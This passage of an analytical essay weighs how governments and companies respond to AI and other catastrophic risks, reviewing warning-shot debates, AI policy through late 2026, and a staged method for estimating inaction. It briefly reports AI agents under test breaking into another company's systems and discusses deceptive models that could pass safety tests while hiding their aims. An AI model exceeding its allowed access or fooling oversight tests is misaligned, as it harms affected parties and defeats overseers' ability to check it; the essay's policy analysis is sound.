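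Schubert replied that people understand oil spills and don't take one as a sign that many more will follow. He thought harm from a new, poorly understood technology that gets more powerful every year would frighten them much more. Hobbhahn had called his story speculative, and by April 2023 he thought events would move faster than it described.

After COVID-19, Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, urged people to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. He saw this as practice for AI. Few people had an economic interest in the research, governments often paid for it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) judged that the effort had achieved approximately nothing. If governments wouldn't restrict a few laboratories after a pandemic, he reasoned, they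 would hardly restrict an enormously profitable industry over a murkier danger.

Several readers disputed the evidence. One familiar with Congress's decision to drop $30 billion for pandemic preparedness blamed a lack of grassroots support in that case. Another had found it easy to influence policy in Britain. A third listed threats that governments had taken seriously, including Y2K, asteroids and insecure Soviet nuclear weapons. A defender of Soares answered that AI was a harder problem than any of these, so a plan for surviving it should not require governments to do better than they ever have. He added that Soares placed more hope in companies.

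Soares's inference works only if problems that are easier in his sense are also easier politically. A ban on gain-of-function research had few powerful opponents but also few voters demanding it, whereas AI regulation has many of both. In May 2025, five years after the pandemic began, President Trump suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Soares had therefore given up too early on getting any response, but five years may be too slow for AI.

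A warning shot could also make people want more AI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that gave humanity a second chance, so any warning would have to come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used such a system to make a bioweapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands and that they had to hurry to build better defences.

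*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists the conditions for an effective warning shot. The event must happen early enough to be useful, and it must be vivid, sudden and surprising. People must blame AI for it and want less AI as a result, and somebody must have a workable policy ready. An AI-made pandemic would be vivid, but investigators might never prove that AI was involved, and doctors would want AI's help in fighting it. Cyberattacks often lack drama. One in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security field. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, never reached the pipeline's controls, but drivers queued for petrol and the White House stepped in.

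A single incident may be unlikely to meet every condition on a long checklist, but AI could cause many incidents. If an incident has happened and has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the other seven conditions, it has a 21% chance of meeting them all. With five such incidents, the chance that at least one meets every condition is 69%. That chance would be lower if the same obstacle affected them all, for example if people always saw AI as the best protection against AI. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* warns campaigners against expecting disasters to win them easy support.

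### The case against an inattentive humanity

In late 2023 Matthew Barnett criticized what he called the assumption of an inattentive humanity. He pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety, hearings in Congress, and a statement about extinction signed by leading AI scientists. These came while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. He thought the timing suggested that impressive language models had prompted them, with no special push from effective altruists.

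Barnett thought the pessimists' assumption came from an older view of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had described a small team in a basement whose AI learns to reprogram itself. In that scenario, the public would have nothing to react to until it was too late. Barnett instead expected capabilities to increase noticeably over years, which would give researchers time to demonstrate failures and regulators time to adapt. He also thought that people often plan ahead on expert advice and would naturally care about not being killed by AI.

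Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. The rules might have developers test a model in a simulation, question it after altering its internal settings, or use another model as a lie detector. He did not claim that such tests would always work. He worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about a lack of rules.

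Flawed AI might also help people notice the danger. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) criticizes theorists for concentrating on the best possible system and neglecting the buggy ones that come before it. If developers release 20 flawed systems before a competent one, and each has a 10% chance of attempting something drastic and failing in public, the chance of at least one such failure is 88%. titotal and the pessimists both expect warnings to come from weaker systems, but they disagree about whether people would draw the right lesson.

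David Scott Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, went further in his August 2026 post *Warning Shots: A Theory*, arguing that governments could act without any catastrophe. Politicians can usually wait for a disaster before acting because it is unlikely to kill them, but a single AI incident could kill everyone. He expects them to treat AI like a possible war with a rival power once they realise this. He also thinks job losses could create the political will to stop AI.

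Krueger's main precedent is the atomic bomb, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they never agreed on how to do it and went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. Leaders who fear a weapon may be more afraid that a rival will get it first. One reader raised a different objection, that most people change their minds about such things only after something visceral, though the reader thought a realistic story or video might be enough.

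### What had happened by December 2026

The table gives an easy benchmark and a hard one for each kind of response.

| Response | Easy benchmark | Met? | Hard benchmark | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public attention | Most voters treat AI as a major issue | Yes, if data centres count | Most voters treat losing control of AI as a priority | Unknown |
| Company action | Developers pause after a serious incident | Yes, briefly | Developers stop building stronger systems until they can show that these are safe | No |
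| Binding law | A large jurisdiction regulates the most advanced models | Yes | The United States requires tests for deception | No |
| International agreement | Major powers discuss AI risks | Yes | Major powers accept enforceable limits | No |

The pessimists' predictions about attention have been their least accurate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in one exit poll from the American midterm elections of November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Hobbhahn's prediction that voters would have other pressing concerns related to AI may still be right, since they may have been worried about data centres raising their electricity bills rather than about existential risk. The poll combined AI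 and data centres, so it can't show how many people were thinking about misaligned AI.

The poll comes closer to measuring priority than a question about worry would, because respondents reported what affected their votes. But a voter can call several issues major, so 56% is not the share who put AI first. The poll can't show whether the gap between concern and priority that Yoon and Yang describe for climate change also exists for AI.

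AI incidents have stayed in the news longer than the few days they lasted in Hobbhahn's story. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. In November, the law firm Crowell & Moring still expected such breaches to push the next Congress towards cybersecurity. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that more than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI safety caucus that month. One of its jobs is to assess the causes of AI failures quickly and inform Congress. Four months is too short to tell whether interest will fade as it did after floods.

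One forecast about researchers' opinions also looks too low. A reader of Soares's post reported in 2022 that a prediction market gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would lead mainstream AI researchers to take the risk more seriously by 2028. By May 2023, many of the best-known AI researchers had signed the statement on extinction. The 7% estimate is defensible only if the arrival of much better language models doesn't count as a prominent event.

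Companies did more than a forecaster would expect if people forgot every incident. In July 2026 an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", kept the speed of AI development in public view. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks. It announced a wider pause in September, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. One of Soares's readers had suggested in 2022 that a warning shot might slow the leading companies without any change in policy. Soares had more hope for companies than for governments, so these pauses don't refute him. But OpenAI's first pause lasted only two weeks, and companies that pause training can decide to resume it. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is also voluntary, although it calls for internal controls and outside auditors.

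Barnett was too optimistic about how steadily regulation would tighten. His leading example, Biden's order, lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had been less helpful to the industry. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

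The states kept legislating. An industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, and 131 became law. California and New York passed safety laws for developers of the most advanced models, and Illinois passed its own law. But Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on giving notice. The privacy group EPIC, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), says the new law drops important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a legislator withdrew a bill that would have made companies publish safety protocols and report incidents, though he plans to bring it back.

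Europe is the clearest counterexample to Hobbhahn's prediction that officials would pass no foundational law before 2030. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. But the EU has postponed many duties for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 or August 2028, so a prediction that governments would delay the costly parts would have been partly right.

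Hobbhahn's prediction still holds for the American Congress. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An early draft would also have blocked state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. One of the bill's two main sponsors is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author.

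Other members of Congress want much more. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. This counts against part of Yudkowsky's argument, since politicians can evidently call for a halt before experts agree that AGI is near. But the bill has yet to become law. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. To override a presidential veto with every member voting, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

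Chip controls may pass sooner. Lau and colleagues report that a scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia strengthened support in both parties for restricting sales to China. In November the Commerce Department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries. Krueger is right that politicians respond strongly to a rival power, but the rival here is China. Such controls might slow Chinese developers while leaving American ones free to go faster.

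Barnett's forecast about deception remains open. The closest federal proposals are for independent audits and for government scientists to test models, and Congress has passed neither. If the chance of adopting suitable rules were the same every year, a 60% chance over the whole period would imply a 78% chance of having none by now, and a 90% chance would imply 53%. The absence of rules is therefore only weak evidence against his forecast. On the same assumption, his range for the remaining eight years falls to about 49–81%. It should fall less if legislators become more likely to act as AI improves, as he expects.

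Soares's pessimism about international agreement has held up best. Governments have held AI summits since 2023, and in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

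### More rules, more risk

Barnett could be right about regulation and Yudkowsky could still be right about the danger. Governments tend to pass more rules as a technology becomes more threatening, so the number of rules can rise together with the risk. Suppose AI poses a 5% risk of catastrophe if nobody responds, and weak rules remove a tenth of it, leaving 4.5%. If better AI later raises the unmitigated risk to 20% and stronger rules remove half, the remaining risk is 10%, more than twice what it was, even though society is doing much more to reduce it. During COVID-19, people also grew more careful as deaths rose, but this did not end the epidemic.

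Rules can also fail to catch deceptive AI, the hardest part of the problem. Barnett reports that Oliver Habryka, a more pessimistic writer, doubted that regulators would ever require tests that a deceptive AI could not fool. If such a model passes an easy test, the result may reassure people when they should worry. Barnett expects regulators to improve the tests as evidence of deception accumulates, but that evidence may come too late if a model hides its aims well enough.

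Even a well-designed rule can stop covering dangerous systems as training methods improve. The FRONTIER Act would cover only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. If training a dangerous system takes four times that amount today and the amount needed halves every year, developers could train one below the threshold after just over two years. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, told a panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI" when he objected to blocking state laws for that long.

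Counting laws can also overstate how much they protect people. Colorado replaced its AI law with one that EPIC thinks protects people less, but its number of AI laws stayed the same. A weak federal law that overrode strong state ones would add one to the national total and could leave developers with fewer duties. As a warning, Barnett cites a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to bypass digital locks and, according to some critics, discouraged the research needed to find security flaws. To judge whether people are reducing the risk from AI, a forecaster has to ask what developers do differently because of a rule, and whether that would prevent a failure that could kill everyone.

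## How to estimate the inaction to expect

A forecaster can numerically estimate inaction toward a danger such as AI, a virus or an asteroid by breaking the question into smaller ones she may be able to answer. The staged estimate below illustrates this with invented inputs. It is not an established model, and nobody has tested it on real risks.

### Four questions and two risks

She begins by choosing a benchmark response and a deadline, which has to allow for the response lag. If a dangerous virus might appear in 2040 and a vaccine factory takes twelve years to plan and build, legislators have to approve it by 2028. She then asks four questions:

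1. What is the chance, n, that the people who could act notice the danger in time?
2. If they notice it, what is the chance, g, that they put it ahead of competing concerns?
3. If they do, what is the chance, j, that enough of them act together to deliver the benchmark?
4. What share of the risk, e, does the benchmark response remove?

The chance of action is a = n × g × j. If U is the unmitigated risk, then

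remaining risk = U × (1 − e × a).

Two hazards could each have an unmitigated risk of 0.20 and a response that removes 60% of it. One might be fast and hidden, such as a virus that spreads before anyone falls ill, and the other slow and visible, such as a crop disease that takes decades to spread across the continents.

| | Fast, hidden risk | Slow, visible risk |
|---|---|---|
| People notice in time | 0.5 | 0.95 |
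| They give it priority | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| They act together | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Chance of action | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Expected inaction | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Remaining risk | 0.175 | 0.127 |

Expected inaction here is 1 − a, because people either take all of the benchmark action or do nothing. A forecaster who gave both risks the average chance of action, 0.41, would estimate the remaining risk at 0.151 in each case. That is too low for the fast risk and too high for the slow one, and it shows the lack of differentiation that Schubert suspected.

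Even certain action would leave a risk of 0.08, so if two people agree about U and e, their estimates of the risk must both fall between 0.08 and 0.20, however much they disagree about inaction. Ord's view that the total risk would be twice as high if people carried on as usual implies that e × a is 0.5. If the remedy removes 60% of the risk, he would have to put the chance of action at 0.83.

### Correlated stages, half measures and harm

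Multiplying the three chances is correct only if g and j are conditional on the earlier steps. A forecaster may take the chance of noticing from disease surveillance records and the chance of joint action from the history of treaties. Those figures are not conditional, and governments that are good at one step are probably good at the others.

Suppose governments turn out to be capable in half of all possible futures and weak in the other half. The three chances for the fast risk are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 with capable governments, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 with weak ones. The averages are still 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. But the chance of action is 0.65 with capable governments and 0.03 with weak ones, which averages 0.34 instead of 0.21. The remaining risk falls to 0.159.

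The steps can also work against one another, for example if people notice a danger mainly when hostile powers accuse each other of causing it. A forecaster who doesn't know how the steps are related can still set limits on the chance of action. The chance that all three steps succeed can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which is 0.5 for the fast risk. It could be zero, because the chances of failure (0.5, 0.3 and 0.4) add up to more than 1. The estimate for the slow risk is more secure, because its chances of failure add up to only 0.45, which puts the chance of action between 0.55 and 0.8.

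The table shows how these limits and some other changes affect the remaining risk.

| Change | Fast, hidden risk | Slow, visible risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.175 | 0.127 |
| The steps reinforce one another as much as possible | 0.140 | 0.104 |
| The steps conflict as much as possible | 0.200 | 0.134 |
| People deliver half the benchmark, which removes 30% of the risk | 0.187 | 0.164 |
| Action has a one-in-five chance of doubling the risk | 0.188 | 0.166 |

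Doing half of the benchmark work may not remove half as much risk as doing all of it. If people take the most effective measures first, half of the work might remove 50% of the slow risk, leaving 0.139. If the benchmark is to seal every laboratory that holds a deadly virus, sealing half of them might remove only 10% of the slow risk, leaving 0.188. Expected inaction is the same in both cases, so the forecaster has to estimate separately how much risk partial action removes.

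Late action also removes part of the risk when a danger is spread over time. If the slow risk is spread evenly over ten years and people deliver the whole benchmark after five, they remove about 60% of the risk in the remaining five years, or 30% of the total. The same delay would make the action useless against a virus that infects everyone within months.

Action can also do harm. A laboratory that studies a virus to prevent a pandemic might let it escape. In the last row of the table, action has an 80% chance of removing 60% of the risk and a 20% chance of doubling it, so on average it removes only 28%. If the chance of doubling rose above 37.5%, action would increase the risk on average, and a forecaster who predicted less inaction would have to predict more danger.

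The overall chance of action also doesn't show whether people act when it matters. Suppose the fast risk is 0.20 because a new virus has a 25% chance of being deadly, and a deadly virus has an 80% chance of causing disaster if no one acts. If governments act 60% of the time against a deadly virus and 8% of the time against a harmless one, the overall chance of action is still 0.21, but the remaining risk is 0.128, almost as low as for the slow risk. If they act only 10% of the time against a deadly virus, because the deadliest are the hardest to detect, the remaining risk is 0.188.

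### Setting the inputs from past episodes

The obvious way to choose n, g and j is to count what happened in comparable episodes. Suppose a researcher finds twelve similar dangers. People noticed six in time, gave priority to four of those six, and acted together on three of those four. The three chances are 6/12, 4/6 and 3/4, and their product is 3/12, the same answer she would get by dividing three successes by twelve episodes.

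Splitting the question into steps is therefore useful only if it brings in more information. The researcher may have only twelve complete episodes but 200 records of how quickly health agencies detected outbreaks, and those records would give a better figure for n. Or she may know something about the new danger that affects only one step, such as that a treaty already exists. If she has neither, the steps only make a simple count look more sophisticated.

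Comparable episodes are scarce, so she also has to decide how far to trust a small group of them. Suppose people acted in half of all the episodes on record, but in both of the two that involved asteroids. Predicting certain action against the next asteroid would put too much faith in two cases, while predicting 0.5 would ignore them. Statisticians compromise by partial pooling, which pulls the figure for a small group towards the overall average:

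estimate = (s + k × m) / (N + k).

Here N is the number of episodes in the group, s the number in which people acted, m the overall average, and k the weight given to that average, measured in episodes. With k = 4, the estimate for asteroids is (2 + 2)/(2 + 4), or 0.67. A group of twenty episodes with action in sixteen would get 0.75, close to its own rate of 0.8. The researcher should choose a small k if groups differ a lot from one another and a large k if they don't. A very large k gives every risk nearly the same estimate.

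She can preserve more of the differences by pooling each estimate towards the rate at which people acted against similar risks. If people acted against 70% of visible dangers but only 30% of hidden ones, m would be 0.7 for a visible danger and 0.3 for a hidden one. A new kind of hidden danger with a single past episode, in which people acted, would then get (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5, or 0.44. A visible one with the same record would get 0.76. This lets her use Schubert's conditions without claiming to know their exact effects, provided that researchers judge visibility by what people could see at the time.

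Some forecasters already have a record of predicting inaction, which makes it possible to correct their new predictions. If p is the new prediction, and p̄ and ō are the averages of past predictions and outcomes, then

corrected prediction = ō + slope × (p − p̄).

In the five invented episodes used earlier to explain the calibration slope, the forecasters predicted 0.70 on average, the outcomes averaged 0.50, and the slope was 2. If those forecasters had predicted 0.79 for the fast risk and 0.39 for the slow one, correcting only the average error would give 0.59 and 0.19. Correcting for the slope as well would give 0.68 and −0.12, and a negative probability is impossible. Fitting the correction to odds instead of probabilities would avoid impossible values, but a slope based on five episodes would still be unreliable.

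Even a fairly large sample can leave the slope very uncertain. *Does Increasing Government Spending on Tertiary Education Provide a Return on Investment?* (2026) tests its predictions of the ten-year change in the share of direct income tax on 22 countries that were not used to build the model. In one version of the model, the slope was 0.83, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 1.37. A prediction 0.30 above average might therefore need to shrink to 0.09 or grow to 0.41 above average. When the interval is this wide, a forecaster should keep the slope close to 1 and correct mainly for the average error.

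The correction should also come from the record of the same forecaster, or at least the same method. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* reports that many of the models it compared were unbiased or underestimated future deaths. Others, including one from Imperial College London, greatly overestimated transmission, even within the first four weeks of a forecast, probably because people and governments reacted as conditions worsened. A correction that suited the Imperial model would have made the models that already underestimated deaths less accurate.

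### How existing risk models treat society's response

Sammy Martin, who had compared early COVID-19 forecasts with what followed, later worked on a model of AI risk in which sleepwalk bias appears by name. The model, described in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (Martin, Chrisman and Englander, 2023), builds on a report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six propositions. Roughly, the first three are that people will be able to build AI systems that plan strategically, will have strong reasons to do so, and will find safe ones much harder to build than unsafe ones; the last three are that the unsafe systems will do enormous damage, permanently take power from humanity, and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures gave a risk of about 5%.

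None of the six propositions is about how society responds. When Martin discussed the model at a workshop, participants found that anyone estimating the chance of enormous damage had to average over very different worlds, including some where warning shots had already led to a strong response and others where AI advanced too quickly for any response. If a reviewer puts that chance at 0.3, we can't tell whether she thinks the danger is 0.3 and expects no response, or thinks it is 0.6 and expects people to halve it.

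Sleepwalk bias is one reason to doubt predictions of existential catastrophe in general, separate from Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate. Users can combine this "outside view" with the estimate and decide how much weight to give each. Martin and colleagues call allowing for the bias an important corrective for outsiders who assess these arguments, but they don't estimate its size. The correction also doesn't depend on how fast or visible the danger is. If the reviewers had already allowed for a strong response when they estimated the six probabilities, a user who then lowered the result for sleepwalk bias would count that response twice.

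The model treats uncertainty about the six inputs as independent, although its builders say they are probably related. They found that making the inputs more uncertain reduced the median estimate from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changed. The same would happen to the chance of action in the staged estimate, since it is also a product. A forecaster who reported the median instead of the mean would predict too much inaction just because she was unsure of her inputs.

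Their discussion of framing raises a more serious problem for the staged estimate. They point out that a longer chain of necessary steps is more likely to leave out other routes to the same result. Leaving out routes to catastrophe makes Carlsmith's estimate too optimistic, whereas leaving out routes to action makes the staged estimate too pessimistic. Suppose that a single company or country has a 20% chance of delivering the benchmark against the fast risk by itself, whether or not everyone else fails. The chance of action then rises from 0.21 to 0.37, and the remaining risk falls to 0.156. A forecaster can therefore build sleepwalk bias into her estimate by assuming that people must respond in one particular way.

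Climate researchers have gone further in modelling the response. *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) simulates people who form opinions about climate policy from those around them and, in some versions, from the weather. Governments raise or lower a carbon price as opinion shifts, but a "status quo bias" determines how large a majority they need before they act. The rest of the world follows the rich countries after a delay. These parts correspond loosely to noticing, priority and joint action.

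Moore and colleagues ran the model 100,000 times and sorted the results into five groups. In the most common group, which had 48% of the runs, emissions peaked in the 2030s and warming reached 2.3°C by the end of the century. Two groups in which policy came decades late made up just over 5% of runs. In another group, governments did as much as in the most common one, but the technology was expensive and ineffective. Warming therefore reached 3°C, which would look like inaction to someone who saw only the temperature.

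The 5% depends on how Moore and colleagues chose their model's settings, so it isn't the probability that the world will sleepwalk. They favoured settings that reproduced public opinion and carbon prices in nine rich countries between 2013 and 2020. The researchers could learn little from those eight years about how governments respond to opinion, and they drew eleven other settings from ranges they had chosen themselves. If they had allowed for more stubborn governments, the model would presumably have produced more late responses. They also didn't test the model on years they hadn't used to choose the settings.

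Other simulations are even further from forecasting what governments will do. *Earth system modeling with endogenous and dynamic human societies* (2019) simulates people who become concerned when they see nature declining around them, influence their acquaintances and vote on energy policy, but the simulation is only meant to illustrate modeling software. *To regulate or not* (2019) uses game theory to study a race to build powerful AI. It identifies conditions in which competitors take risks that are bad for society, and finds that these conditions become more common as more competitors join. Policymakers could respond with rewards and sanctions, so the model helps show when regulation would be useful, but not whether anyone would adopt it.

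### Testing models on decisions they have not seen

A model can describe past decisions very well and still be useless for predicting new ones. Quaiyyum (2026), in *That Time of the Year Again*, studied a slow, visible problem that governments face repeatedly. The law fixes public employees' pay in money terms, so inflation erodes it until the government acts. Quaiyyum modelled governments in eleven countries as planners who weigh the drawbacks of acting against those of waiting.

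The model reproduced the past well. In the countries with yearly decisions that passed a check set in advance, 31 of 34 statistics about pay fell within the range it implied. But when Quaiyyum left out a block of years, re-estimated the model and used it to predict the missing decisions, it did worse than assuming the same probabilities every year. Outside Portugal and Spain, a version in which governments don't look ahead fitted the decisions equally well. The model had these problems even with routine, well-recorded decisions, so a forecaster should be wary of any elaborate model of how governments will respond to something new.

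Researchers have also begun to simulate policymaking with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies that used these models to simulate people, 15 of which checked their simulations only for whether they seemed plausible. The benchmark itself contains 1,233 laws, regulations and other policy documents about AI. Models can learn from cases before 2024 and must then predict whether later proposals passed, whom they affected, and whether they helped or harmed those people.

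Le and colleagues compared separate simulated actors, who could exchange messages, with a single model that considered everyone at once. A model further trained on the historical record predicted who gains and who loses better than either, so a more detailed breakdown isn't necessarily more accurate. The separate actors were still useful for seeing how coalitions might form. The benchmark starts from policies someone has already written, so it can't test whether governments would have noticed a danger or proposed anything in time.

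COVID-19 provides the best evidence that modelling people's response to a threat can improve forecasts. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) examined 490,210 predictions of American deaths, made by 61 models for up to 20 weeks ahead. It also tested a very simple model in which people respond to deaths, as in the feedback model described earlier. For each of 46 dates, this model was fitted only to data available by then. It ranked second among all the models at horizons of more than five weeks. Without the behavioural response, it did worse than most of the others.

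However, a forecast that deaths would stay at their latest level also beat many of the models. Rahmandad and colleagues explain this by the same feedback, which tends to hold the reproduction number near 1. The constant forecast benefits from this feedback without modeling it. Base rates for inaction may work similarly, because the share of past dangers that people dealt with already includes the effects of fear, free-riding and elections.

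Rahmandad and colleagues built their model after the event, so hindsight may have helped them choose what to include. Epidemics in neighbouring states also rose and fell together, so a model that predicted one wave correctly by luck would seem accurate in many states. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that comparisons based on dozens of data points can mislead and that reliable ones need thousands, but there are not thousands of existential risks, or even of comparable smaller risks, to use as data.

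Just before each prediction, they reset the model to match the latest data, which noticeably improved forecasts for about the first eight weeks. A forecaster can easily do the same with the staged estimate, updating it as events unfold. For example, if officials detect the fast risk in time, the first chance becomes 1, the chance of action doubles to 0.42, and the remaining risk falls to 0.150.

### Scoring the estimate and when a base rate is better

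To make the estimate testable, the forecaster should write down in advance the benchmark, the deadline and what would count as success at each step. For example, she might say that officials have noticed a risk if a national health agency publishes an assessment of it by 2028, and have given it priority if a legislature funds a response by 2030. She can score each probability with the Brier score, and her predicted level of inaction by its squared difference from the final level. If publishing the estimate could change the response, she can give it to someone who will keep it sealed.

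Other people can estimate the same steps. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* describes how the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's argument and give their own probabilities. Comparing the estimates can show which step people disagree about, though not who is right.

Researchers who want to test the method on history should leave out whole episodes at a time. If they fit it to one country's response to the ozone hole and test it on another's, they are partly testing it on the episode they fitted it to. They should also remove one part of the method at a time. In the education study, a version without any effect of spending predicted the tax share as accurately as the full model, with typical errors of 6.11 percentage points for both. If a staged estimate is equally accurate without the question about joint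 action, that question isn't improving the estimate.

The standard to beat is a base rate, which gives every risk the same chance of action. Suppose the true chance is 0.3 for half of all risks and 0.7 for the rest. Someone who always says 0.5 gets an average Brier score of 0.25, while someone who knew the true chances would get 0.21 (lower is better). A staged estimate with a typical error of x scores 0.21 + x², so it beats the base rate only if x is below 0.2. In general, a staged estimate is better only when its typical error is smaller than the typical gap between the true chances and the base rate.

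Small errors at each step can use up that margin. If a forecaster set each of the three chances for the slow risk 0.1 too low, she would put the chance of action at 0.42 instead of 0.61, an error of 0.19. A base rate is therefore likely to be more accurate when there are few episodes, when the risks are very similar, or when the forecaster has to guess most of the inputs. The staged estimate is most likely to do better when there is good evidence that a risk differs from the others at one step, such as a virus that existing tests can't detect.

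The forecaster can also average the staged estimate and the base rate. If both have a typical error of 0.2 and their errors are unrelated, averaging them improves the score from 0.25 to 0.23. Proving that any such method works would still take a long time. Even a forecaster who knew the true chances in the example would need about 84 scored risks to show, by the usual standard of two standard errors, that she was better than the base rate.

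These scores would test only predictions of whether people act, not estimates of U, the risk if nobody responds, or e, the share of that risk that a response removes. A forecaster could predict budgets and treaties very well and still be badly wrong about the danger that remains after governments have funded everything she expected. Drills, laboratory experiments and smaller outbreaks can provide some evidence about e.
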